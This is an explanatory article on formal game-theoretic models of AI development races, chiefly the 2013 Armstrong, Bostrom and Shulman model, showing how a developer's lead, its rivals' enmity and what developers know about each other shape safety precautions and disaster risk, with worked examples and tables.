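# How lead size affects safety precautions in formal models of AI races

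## What a formal model of an AI race contains

In an AI race, developers compete to be the first to build a very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Game theorists, who study decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, have built mathematical models of such races since at least 2013. They represent companies or states with a few numbers and rules, then use these to work out how careful a self-interested developer would be.

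*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the best-known of these models. Its central result is that the winner takes more care when the lead is larger, where the lead is the difference in capability between the developer in front and the next one. In the same model, extra competitors usually make a disaster more likely. Better knowledge of one's rivals can also do so, which is less obvious. Later work has changed the assumptions, most recently in November 2026, and some of these conclusions have held up better than others.

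At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would require coordination. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. According to the Forum's transcript, he said his company could not simply slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar speed, and an agreement binding both sides would be very hard to enforce. He was confident that he and Hassabis could work it out if the competition were only between the two of them. On another panel that week, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he answered "I think so", according to the newsletter Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

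By September, Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit how fast they develop, as Gan points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

### Developers, precautions, prize and disaster

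The players in these models are developers, which may represent companies or states. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each developer has a capability c, a number for how good it is at building AI. Each capability is drawn at random between zero and an upper limit µ, the capability spread. Each developer then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution).

Precautions slow a developer down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer's score is its capability minus its level of safety, c − s, and the highest score wins. Gan models the trade-off through compute, meaning the chips a company runs and the electricity they use. Compute that goes into safety research or customer services is not available for making models more capable. In Gan's model, a company that halves the share of compute it spends on capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, finishes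 in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only 4.1 months because the total supply of compute keeps growing, so the slower company has more compute when it reaches each later stage.

The prize goes to whoever wins and avoids disaster. Armstrong and colleagues set the value of a developer's own success at 1 and the value of a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a developer does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests two reasons why a company's enmity might be below 1: being first may not bring a very large advantage, and a disaster might wreck the wider economy on which the company depends. For two developers A and B, these values give A an expected payoff of

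(chance that A wins) × s of A + (1 − e) × (chance that B wins) × s of B.

In this formula, Armstrong and colleagues use the safety level s to represent both the precautions a developer takes and the probability that its AI, once built, causes no disaster.

Models in which time passes represent the risk of disaster as a hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes per unit of time, given that it has not struck yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a probability of about 11 percent over a year. Models differ on where the hazard comes from. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) assumes that it comes from developing the technology, so a firm that stops can keep benefiting from what it has built at no further risk. Their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which came two months later, assumes instead that the hazard depends on how far the most capable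 AI exceeds a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions. The danger then continues through a pause until safety catches up. Gan includes both kinds of hazard. Whether slowing down helps depends a good deal on which kind a model assumes.

### Equilibrium, with an example

Theorists predict what developers will do by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own choice.

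Suppose two equally capable developers, A and B, have the maximum enmity of 1, so each cares only about winning safely. If their precautions match, each has a 50% chance of winning. Otherwise, the developer with fewer precautions raises its chance by one percentage point for every 0.01 of difference. A's payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety level.

A and B both start at full precautions, where each has a payoff of 0.5. If A cuts its safety level to 0.75, its chance of winning rises to 75 percent, and three quarters of those wins are safe, so its payoff rises to 0.56 while B's falls to 0.25. B's best reply is to cut its safety level to 0.625, below A's, and A then has reason to go lower still.

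| | Safety of A | Safety of B | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| A cuts | 0.75 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 19% |
| B replies | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 33% |
| A replies | 0.5625 | 0.625 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 41% |
| Equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

From B's reply onwards, each cut is half the size of the one before, and both safety levels settle at 0.5. If A then went down to 0.4, it would win 60 percent of the time, but only 40 percent of those wins would be safe, for a payoff of 0.24. If it went up to 0.6, it would win 40 percent of the time and 60 percent of those wins would be safe, so the payoff would again be 0.24. With both at 0.5, each developer's payoff is 0.25, and neither can improve on it by moving alone. Both had a payoff of 0.5 at the start, and neither has gained an advantage over the other. Armstrong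 and colleagues suggest that a real race might reach its equilibrium this way, with each team cutting safety slightly in response to the others.

Reporters tend to call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, as Transformer did in January and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) did in July. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. The Davos statements fit this game and one in *Racing to Ruin* equally well. In the latter, when the risk is high enough relative to the profit from going further, a firm wants to stop if its rival stops and continue if its rival continues. Proof that the rival had stopped would lead such a firm to stop too, whereas a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing to pull ahead. The two games therefore need different remedies,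 and an executive who says that a pause by everyone would be better than a race could be describing either one.

### The unit of a lead

In the static models, where each developer chooses once, a lead is measured in the same units as the score c − s. Going from full precautions to none raises a developer's score by 1, as much as one extra unit of capability does. A lead of 0.5 therefore offsets a rival's decision to drop half its precautions. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.2 and the laggard 0.7. With full precautions, the leader scores 0.2. The laggard ties if it cuts its safety level to 0.5 and wins if it cuts any further.

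This unit has no fixed equivalent in months or chips. If full precautions would delay a developer by a year, a six-month head start is a lead of 0.5. If they would delay it by six months, the same head start is a lead of 1, and the leader could take every precaution and still tie with a laggard that took none. Converting a head start in months into a lead in the model therefore requires an estimate of how long full precautions would take. The capability spread µ is measured in the same unit. For two developers the average lead is a third of µ, so at µ = 3 it is 1, enough to offset the delay from full precautions, while at µ = 0.3 it is 0.1 and skimping on precautions decides most races.

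In static models, chance sets the lead, and developers can use it to take precautions but can't change its size. In dynamic models, their choices change the lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A lead of G is therefore the capability a firm gains by racing for G units of time. The lead stays the same while both firms race. If the leader slows to 0.6 and the laggard keeps racing, the lead shrinks by 0.4 per unit of time, so a lead of 0.5 is gone after 1.25 units.

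The leader in that model must also consider the distance between its own capability and the safety threshold. Pausing makes the leader safer by shrinking this distance, but it also shrinks its lead.

### Assumptions that differ from model to model

Developers choose only once in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model and in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which builds on it. Other models let developers choose repeatedly. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams play a series of rounds, choose safe or unsafe development in each, and divide each round's income in proportion to their speed. If unsafe development were one and a half times as fast as safe development, a team that was alone in choosing it would take 60 percent of that round's income. Repetition matters because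 a developer can respond to what its rival did before, matching either restraint or racing. Gan's model also runs over time, but each company chooses the share of its compute that goes to research once and keeps it fixed.

The models also differ on how likely the better performer is to win. In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this too strong because research involves luck, so they give the weaker side some chance of winning. A parameter called decisiveness sets how small that chance is. The two models by Fudenberg and Koh have no finish line. Each firm earns continuous profits, which rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, until a disaster ends both firms' profits.

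Models usually assume a shared disaster, in which one developer's accident would ruin everyone. Part of the benefit of a developer's caution then goes to its rivals, and a self-interested developer ignores that part. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The alternative is a private disaster, which falls only on the developer that took the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used private risk and varied its size to see whether people respond more to the danger or to their position in the race. Results from one setting do not necessarily hold in the other, because a private disaster removes only one developer from the race, while a shared one removes them all.

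Finally, developers may know everyone's capability (public information), only their own (private information) or nobody's (no information). Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that the no-information case was close to reality, because research groups knew what money and talent they had but had little idea how hard AI was to build or which approach would succeed. In dynamic models, it also matters when developers learn things, because they may find out about a rival's progress or its decision to stop only after a delay.

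### What a model can and cannot show

Given a set of assumptions, a race model can show which way an incentive pushes developers, but it cannot measure how dangerous any real race is. In the invented case of A and B, the disaster risk of 50 percent depends on the assumption that cutting precautions by 0.01 raises a developer's chance of winning by one percentage point. If the same cut raised it by half a point, both developers would keep every precaution and the risk would be zero. If it raised it by two points, the risk would be 75 percent. Nobody knows the true figure for any AI company, but across all three versions, the more a developer gains by cutting precautions, the less careful it is.

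Some authors caution against relying too much on their own numbers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing as a table of payoffs before arguing against it, with the caution that readers should focus on the order of the payoffs and put little weight on their size. Gan's model is far more detailed. In its baseline, three companies race through the decisive period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Both figures are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes the result as a scenario, not an estimate. Gan also adjusted how strongly the companies respond to competition until they chose the assumed speed, and reports that no adjustment achieves this if the period is shorter than about 13 months.

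Whether slower development is safer can also depend on a model's assumptions. Most of these models treat it as safer, and in Gan's baseline it is, because safety research gets more time before each new level of capability. But Gan also works through a case in which advanced AI poses a constant risk while it is in use, and training the next model poses none. In that case, going slower raises the total risk because the company is exposed to the danger for longer.

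## How the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model ties safety to the lead

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, each of n developers has a capability c, drawn uniformly from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s once. The developer with the highest c − s wins. The model does not represent time, so going slower cannot prolong anyone's exposure to danger.

In the model, safety depends on the lead when developers' capabilities are public information. Developers that cannot see each other's capabilities cannot respond to a lead, and they behave differently.

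### Safety equals the lead divided by enmity

Suppose the leader has chosen a safety level s, and consider what the laggard can do about it. The laggard is behind by Δ in capability, so it draws level if its own safety level is s − Δ and wins if it goes any lower. Winning there is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, since that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, because a rival's safe success counts for 1 − e. Overtaking therefore pays only if

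s − Δ > (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. If the leader takes more precautions than Δ/e, the laggard will overtake it. If it takes fewer, it adds risk to a race that it would have won anyway. So it chooses

s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if the lead is larger than e.

At an enmity of 0.8, a leader with a lead of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.5. To win, the laggard would have to cut its own safety level to 0.1, for a payoff of 0.1. Staying behind has a payoff of 0.2 × 0.5, which is also 0.1, so the laggard gains nothing by cutting safety to win. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.2. It would do so, because its payoff would be just under 0.2, compared with 0.12 for staying behind.

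| Lead (at e = 0.8) | Leader's safety | Disaster risk | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 75% | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 75% | 25% | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |

The laggard never wins in these cases. The leader gives up precautions only so that the laggard has no reason to overtake. The laggard is also better off when it is further behind, because it still gains something if the leader succeeds safely, and a larger lead makes that more likely.

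Two developers that know they are exactly level take no precautions, because even the smallest cut in precautions by either would decide the race. In the earlier example, the equally matched A and B stopped cutting at 0.5 because a small cut there only improved their odds of winning.

This argument doesn't yet rule out a second equilibrium. If the leader took more care, it would lose to the laggard, whose safety level is s − Δ, or 0.1 when the lead is 0.4. If the laggard instead took no precautions, the leader would have to lower its own level to 0.4, and neither could then gain by moving alone, so this is also an equilibrium. But it requires the laggard to make a choice that can only hurt it, because it would be certain to cause a disaster if it won. If developers avoid such choices, Δ/e is the only level left.

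Enmity matters as much as the lead. When e is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.4. When e is 0.3, the same lead is enough for full precautions. The laggard could still win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.6, but it would value that win at just under 0.6 and a safe success by the leader at 0.7, so it prefers to let the leader win.

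### The average race and the effect of extra developers

To calculate the disaster risk before anyone's capability is known, Armstrong and colleagues average over all possible leads. The n capabilities divide the range from 0 to µ into n + 1 gaps of equal average size. The lead is one of these gaps, so its average is µ/(n + 1). Small leads are the most likely, since the probability density of a lead Δ is n(µ − Δ)ⁿ⁻¹/µⁿ.

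If µ is no larger than e, no lead is ever more than the leader needs, and the disaster risk is one minus the average lead divided by enmity:

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

If µ is larger than e, some leads exceed e. The excess buys no further safety, because the leader is already taking every precaution, so a second term corrects for it:

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

When enmity (e) and the capability spread (µ) both equal 1, the risk is 67 percent for two developers and 83 percent for five. Both formulas depend only on the ratio of µ to e, so halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the capability spread.

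| µ divided by e | Two developers | Three developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 88% | 92% |
| 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 2 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| 4 | 23% | 32% | 45% |
| 10 | 10% | 14% | 22% |

An extra developer raises the risk in every row, only because it shrinks the average lead. However many rivals the leader has, it needs to deter only the closest, and with more developers the closest is likely to be closer.

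An additional developer lowers safety on average, but a particular newcomer may have no effect or even raise it. Suppose the two developers in a race have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.8, so the leader takes half of the possible precautions. A third developer at 0.3 changes nothing. A third at 0.8 cuts the lead to 0.1 and the leader's safety to 12.5 percent. But if capabilities can reach 2 and the newcomer is at 1.9, it leads by 1.0 and takes every precaution.

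Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. In their formulas, a merger only reduces the number of developers by one, but when capabilities are known, its effect depends heavily on which groups merge. With developers at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, a merger of the top two that stays at 0.9 widens the lead from 0.1 to 0.6. A merger of the bottom two leaves the lead at 0.1 if the merged group stays at 0.8, and halves it if pooling their staff and chips raises the group to 0.85.

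Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are less hopeful about changing the capability spread, which depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour lines of research in which skimping on safety gains little. Enmity looks easier to reduce, and they propose doing so through joint projects, shared discoveries and agreements on common aims.

### What happens when the assumptions change

When Armstrong and colleagues published the model in *AI & Society* in 2016, they added a final sentence to the abstract that made the practical lessons conditional on the results persisting "in more realistic models and analysis". Several of the model's simplifications affect the formula s = Δ/e, some much more than others.

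The model's trade-off between safety and speed is linear, so each added precaution slows a developer by the same amount. If a breakthrough halved that slowdown, so that the score became c − s/2, the laggard would have to cut its precautions twice as far to make up the same lead, and the leader could double its safety level. Any reduction in the slowdown would let the leader be safer, until it was taking full precautions.

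A safety breakthrough need not reduce risk under a more general trade-off between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model in which developers choose between the two, and a more capable AI also brings a larger benefit. A breakthrough lets a developer keep its performance and run less risk, or accept the old risk and perform better. Competition can push developers to take the whole gain as performance, which leaves the world as unsafe as before. Safety improves reliably only once developers reach a level of performance that is prohibitively expensive to exceed. Modeling Cooperation concludes that small safety advances may do the least good among companies that are already fairly careful, because those companies still have room to speed up. A breakthrough can even raise the total risk in this model, but only under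 restrictive assumptions that the group considers very unlikely to hold in practice.

**Safety is a matter of degree.** In practice, governments may face a cruder choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives two states only two options, to pause at a safety level of 1 or to race at 0.85, and luck plays some part in who wins. A larger lead still makes the leader more cautious. For example, suppose that the winner gets everything, luck matters little and the laggard pauses. By the paper's formula, a leader with no lead pauses only if the harm from a disaster would be at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win. At a lead of 0.1 the threshold falls to 0.4, and at 0.2 the leader pauses however small the harm. The laggard's threshold rises as the lead grows.

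Roussel and colleagues also allow a disaster to be far worse than losing, and they present this as a departure from the 2013 model, but most of the difference is a change of scale. They set a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 1 − W and a disaster at −C. Rescaling these payoffs so that a disaster is worth 0 and a safe win 1, as in the 2013 model, gives an enmity of W/(1 + C). If W is 1 and C is 4, enmity is 0.2, and a lead of 0.2 is enough for full precautions. In the 2013 model, greater fear of disaster therefore has the same effect on a state's behavior as lower enmity toward its rival.

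The team with the highest score always wins, so the leader can work out exactly how much care it can take and still win. If a lower-scoring team could win by luck, staying just far enough ahead would no longer guarantee a win, and the simple formula would fail.

In the model, only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues defend this in a footnote, arguing that a team that gets to a disastrous AI first by taking fewer precautions has, by definition, won the race. This does not cover a team that loses and then finishes its own AI anyway. At an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the trailing team's is 0.1. If both finished at those levels, with independent risks, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 5 percent instead of 50. The difference indicates how much danger the model leaves out, though the 5 percent is not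 a prediction, because developers who foresaw this would choose differently.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) examined both possibilities in a model where developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. They asked whether a government that wants to avoid a disaster should provide cheaper compute to the stronger of two developers, which widens the lead, or to the weaker one.

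When only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is safer than helping the weaker one in nearly all cases, except when higher performance makes safety much easier to achieve. When any developer can cause a disaster and safety becomes much harder as performance rises, helping the stronger developer is again better, because a wider lead takes some of the pressure off it. If safety becomes only slightly harder, helping the stronger developer is worse, because the weaker one falls further behind and cuts corners, which can now cause a disaster. This last result is the most serious challenge to the 2013 result among these variations, since it reverses the effect of a larger lead under an assumption at least as plausible as the original. Jensen and colleagues established it by computing equilibria for many sets of values, so the pattern is well tested but not proven.

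The 2013 model fixes each developer's capability by chance, whereas real developers buy much of theirs. This difference matters for small leads. With two developers, Jensen and colleagues found that a sufficiently large subsidy to one of them brings the chance of a safe outcome as close to certainty as one likes. Its rival can hardly compete any more, so the subsidised developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. But a moderate subsidy often lowers safety, because the developer puts the extra compute into performance and safety fails to keep up. A policy of building up a leader could therefore do harm if it stopped halfway. The finding about large subsidies also assumes a fixed prize. If a better AI is worth more in itself, even an unchallenged leader has a reason to keep pushing performance.

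The model assumes that all teams have the same enmity, but this assumption is easy to relax. The leader's own enmity does not enter the derivation, because the laggard decides whether to overtake. Even a leader that detests its rival can take full precautions if the rival does not much mind losing, but a leader with a bitter rival cannot, however good-natured the leader is.

A leader with several rivals has to deter each of them from overtaking, and the rival that most limits the leader's precautions may not be the closest. Suppose one rival is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and another is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 0.8. The first would not overtake even if the leader took full precautions, but the second would if the leader's precautions were above 0.5, so the leader sets them at 0.5.

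### When safety helps a developer win

The model scores each developer as c − s, so every precaution lowers a developer's score. Critics object that for many products precautions would raise it, because people pay extra for safety and avoid companies with a record of accidents. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. If precautions raised a developer's score, each developer would take all of them whatever its lead, and neither Δ nor e would affect the outcome.

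Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher who worked on the safety-performance model described above, accepted part of this in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that competition will reward safety if it is a critical part of winning, and suggested using the word "safety" only for measures that do not also improve performance. On that reading, a developer with a safety level of 0 still does as much for safety as helps it compete, but no more.

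This preserves the model's logic but makes s harder to measure, because the line between the two kinds of safety depends on what customers notice and what regulators punish. How much is left over is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs by type of harm.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a market in which the objection largely succeeds. An AI provider sells other firms access to its model and can charge them more if the model is safer. Competition among those firms generally leads to more investment in safety. But these competitors are the provider's customers, while the 2013 model is about rivalry between developers. The analysis also concentrates on lower-impact errors, which a customer can suffer and pay to avoid. If a disaster would strike everyone, a customer who pays for a safer model gets only a tiny part of the benefit. Dafoe made the same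 distinction when he said he meant the safety of the developer, and maybe of the world, not that of a consumer choosing a product. For the kind of disaster in the 2013 model, the assumption that only the winner can cause one seems to me more doubtful than the assumption that precautions cost speed.

### Sharing the prize

Because the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, anything that lowers enmity by making losing less bad for a team has the same effect as a larger lead. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack apply this to a 2020 proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, under which developers would promise to give a share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes.

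Call the pledged share τ. The effect depends on what developers think of the causes, which the paper expresses as a donation enmity, here d. At d = 0 a donation is as good to them as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The donated part is worth the same to a developer whoever wins, so only the part that the winner keeps is worth fighting over. Enmity falls from e to

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd),

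and the leader's safety is now Δ divided by this smaller number.

In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader takes half of the possible precautions. If both developers pledge half of the prize to causes they like fairly well, with d at 0.2, enmity drops to 0.44 and the leader's safety rises to 90 percent. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.81, and the laggard's from 0.10 to 0.45. A pledge of 56 percent is enough for full precautions and raises the leader's expected payoff to 0.89. Pledging more adds no safety and lowers that payoff, to 0.80 for a pledge of the whole prize.

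A company could profit from pledging to give away more than half of its winnings because, without the pledge, half of its victories end in disaster and are worth nothing. For the same reason, developers have the most to gain from such a clause when the race is most dangerous, with many competitors, high enmity or a small capability spread. A leader already far enough ahead to take every precaution gains nothing from a clause and would rather not sign.

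Developers may be willing to make a pledge either before or after they learn who is ahead. Beforehand, two developers with µ at 2 and e at 0.5 would both agree to pledge the entire prize if d is no higher than about 0.4. Once capabilities are public, a leader at half precautions would accept a suitable clause for any d up to 0.67. Bova and colleagues conclude that developers who sign early would seldom want to withdraw after learning where they stand, although the leader might ask for a smaller pledge.

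Keeping the promise after the race is harder. The clause in their model takes effect only if every competitor signs, which removes the temptation to let others make the sacrifice. But the winner would still be tempted to keep the money, and might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it. If the laggard expects the winner to keep the money, the pledge does not reduce the laggard's enmity, and the leader returns to half precautions.

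## What changes when developers know less about each other

A leader can set its precautions at its lead divided by enmity only if it knows how far behind its rivals are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also solved their 2013 model for the two cases in which the leader doesn't know this. In the private information case, each developer knows its own capability but not its rivals', and in the no information case, it doesn't know even its own. In both cases, developers still know the number of rivals, the enmity and the capability spread µ.

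Armstrong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the danger increases as developers know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Their formulas fully support this only for a developer's own capability. On average, the race never becomes safer when developers learn their own capability, but it sometimes does when they then also learn everyone else's.

### No information

Developers that know nothing about anyone's capability are all in the same position, so the natural equilibrium is for all n to choose the same safety level s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one developer cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε while the others stay at s.

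The cut raises the developer's score by ε, so it now also wins the races in which its best rival was ahead by less than ε. This has probability ε/µ regardless of the number of developers, because adding rivals gives the developer more to overtake but makes each one proportionally less likely to be in front. Winning in place of a rival is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the gain from the cut is ε × es/µ.

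The cost comes from the races that the developer would have won anyway. These are a fraction 1/n of the total, and in each of them the chance of disaster rises by ε. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), or s = 1 if µ is at least en.

The disaster risk is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

The equally matched A and B, who settled at half precautions, fit this formula. Their enmity was 1, and cutting precautions by 0.01 raised a developer's chance of winning by one percentage point, which corresponds to µ = 1. Larger changes in precautions would not raise its payoff either. With capabilities spread between 0 and 1, a developer that cut its precautions from 0.5 to 0.25 would win 72 percent of the time, for a payoff of 0.18 instead of 0.25. If it raised them to 0.75, it would win 28 percent of the time, for a payoff of 0.21.

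Extra developers raise the risk here because each developer wins less often and so has less to lose by winning unsafely, while the gain from cutting precautions stays the same. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, two developers take every precaution, three take two thirds of them and five take 40 percent.

### Private information

A developer that knows its own capability x can make its precautions depend on it, so in equilibrium every developer now follows the same rule, s(x). Armstrong and colleagues assume that under this rule a more capable developer always ends up with a higher score, since otherwise a developer could improve its chances by destroying some of its own capability. The most capable developer therefore wins, so a developer with capability x wins with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that all n − 1 rivals have capability below x.

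If this developer cuts its safety level by ε, the cost is again ε times its chance of winning anyway, or ε(x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The gain depends on how close together the scores are. Stronger developers spend part of their advantage on precautions, so scores differ by less than capabilities do. If safety rises by s′ for each extra unit of capability, the score rises by only 1 − s′. A cut of ε is then enough to overtake rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′) higher. The probability that the best rival is in that narrow range is its width multiplied by (n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/µⁿ⁻¹, and each win gained this way is worth es. Setting the gain equal to the cost and cancelling what they share leaves

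e(n − 1)s/(1 − s′) = x.

A rule in which safety is proportional to capability, s = kx, solves this. Then s′ is k, the equation becomes e(n − 1)k = 1 − k, and k is 1/(en − e + 1). The rule is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if x is at least en − e + 1.

With two developers, each takes a share of the possible precautions equal to its capability divided by 1 + e, where e is the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, a developer with a capability of 0.3 takes a fifth of the possible precautions, one at 0.75 takes half, and one at 1.5 or above takes them all.

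To get the disaster risk, average over the winner's capability. The most capable of n developers has an average capability of nµ/(n + 1). If µ is below en − e + 1, nobody is strong enough to take full precautions, and the risk is

1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

If µ is larger, only winners below en − e + 1 take any risk, and the formula becomes

(en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ).

This is the probability that all n developers are below en − e + 1, multiplied by the average risk in such races, 1/(n + 1).

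### The three cases compared

The table gives the disaster risk for two developers.

| Enmity (e) | Capability spread (µ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

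The no-information case is the safest in every row, and the formulas imply that this holds for any number of developers. When capabilities are public, the average lead is µ/(n + 1), so average safety is at most µ/(e(n + 1)), which is less than µ/(en).

Private information is also worse than no information, because weaker developers cut their precautions more than stronger ones do. This brings their scores closer together, so a developer that cuts further overtakes more rivals. Developers with no information all take the same precautions, so their scores stay as far apart as their capabilities.

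Risk can be higher in either the private or the public case. At e = 1 and µ = 2, knowing the rival's capability raises the risk from 33 to 42 percent, which is consistent with the general claim in the abstract. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, it lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent, so that claim is too strong. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that public information can be safer when µ and e are both low, but they repeated the general claim in the abstract of the 2016 journal version.

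The exception is also wider than "low enmity" suggests. When µ is below e, public information is safer than private at any enmity short of 1, although the difference is small when enmity is high. At an enmity of exactly 1 the two risks are equal until µ passes 1. For two developers with an enmity of up to about 0.6, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two only when

µ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e).

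The threshold is 1.67 at an enmity of 0.5 and 4.1 at an enmity of 0.1. Emery-Xu and colleagues write this condition with (1 + e) cubed, but the 2013 risk formulas give (1 + e) squared.

### A weak field or a close second

With private information, the winner takes risks only if its own capability is low. Since the most capable developer wins, this happens only when every developer is weak. With public information, even a very strong leader takes risks if the runner-up is close.

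Suppose two developers have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 4. With private information, a race carries some risk only if both capabilities are below 1.5, which happens in 14 percent of races. The average risk in those races is a third, so the overall risk is 4.7 percent. With public information, a race carries some risk whenever the lead is below 0.5. That happens in 23 percent of races, and the average risk in those races is about half, so the overall risk is 12 percent.

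If the capability spread µ doubles from 4 to 8, the private-information risk falls to a quarter, because each of the two developers is half as likely to be weak. The public-information risk only halves, because it depends on a single gap. With n developers and a large µ, the private-information risk shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ and the public-information risk in proportion to 1/µ.

At µ = 1, private information loses this advantage because no developer can reach 1.5, so every winner takes less than full precautions. With public information, the winner can still take full precautions in the quarter of races where the lead is 0.5 or more.

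In a single race between two developers, how learning the laggard's capability affects the leader's precautions depends on what that capability is. A leader whose own capability is below 1 + e becomes more careful if the laggard's is less than the leader's divided by 1 + e, which is two thirds of the leader's capability at an enmity of 0.5 and half at an enmity of 1. A leader at or above 1 + e already takes every precaution, so learning about its rival can only make it less careful. Such leaders are common when µ is large, which is why secrecy then looks better.

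Lower enmity also raises safety much more when capabilities are public. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, a leader with a small known lead doubles its safety level, from Δ to 2Δ. With private information, a developer's safety level rises by only a third, from x/2 to x/1.5. Each developer cares less about winning, but the scores are also closer together, so a given cut in precautions wins more races. For two developers, scores cover half the range of capabilities at an enmity of 1, a third of it at 0.5 and an eleventh at 0.1.

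These effects offset each other enough that, with private information, a substantial risk remains even when enmity is almost zero. At µ = 1, as enmity approaches zero, the risk for two developers falls towards zero with public information, but towards 33 percent with private information. If enmity were exactly zero, everyone could take full precautions and nobody would have a reason to deviate. With any enmity, the weakest developers gain by cutting precautions a little, those just above them cut theirs to stay in front, and the cuts spread upwards through the whole range.

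The pledges in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, which work by reducing enmity, lower the risk more when developers can see who is ahead. In the earlier example, pledging half of the prize cut enmity from 0.8 to 0.44. At µ = 1, that pledge lowers the risk from 59 to 38 percent if capabilities are public, but only from 63 to 54 percent if they are private.

### How extra developers can lower the risk

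With public information, adding developers always increases risk on average, because the lead shrinks. This pattern does not hold with private information when the capability spread is large. The table shows the risk at an enmity of 0.5.

| Developers | Private, µ = 1 | Private, µ = 4 | Public, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 63% | 3.1% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 68% | 3.1% | 22.1% |
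| 5 | 72% | 4.0% | 26.5% |
| 6 | 76% | 6.4% | 30.6% |

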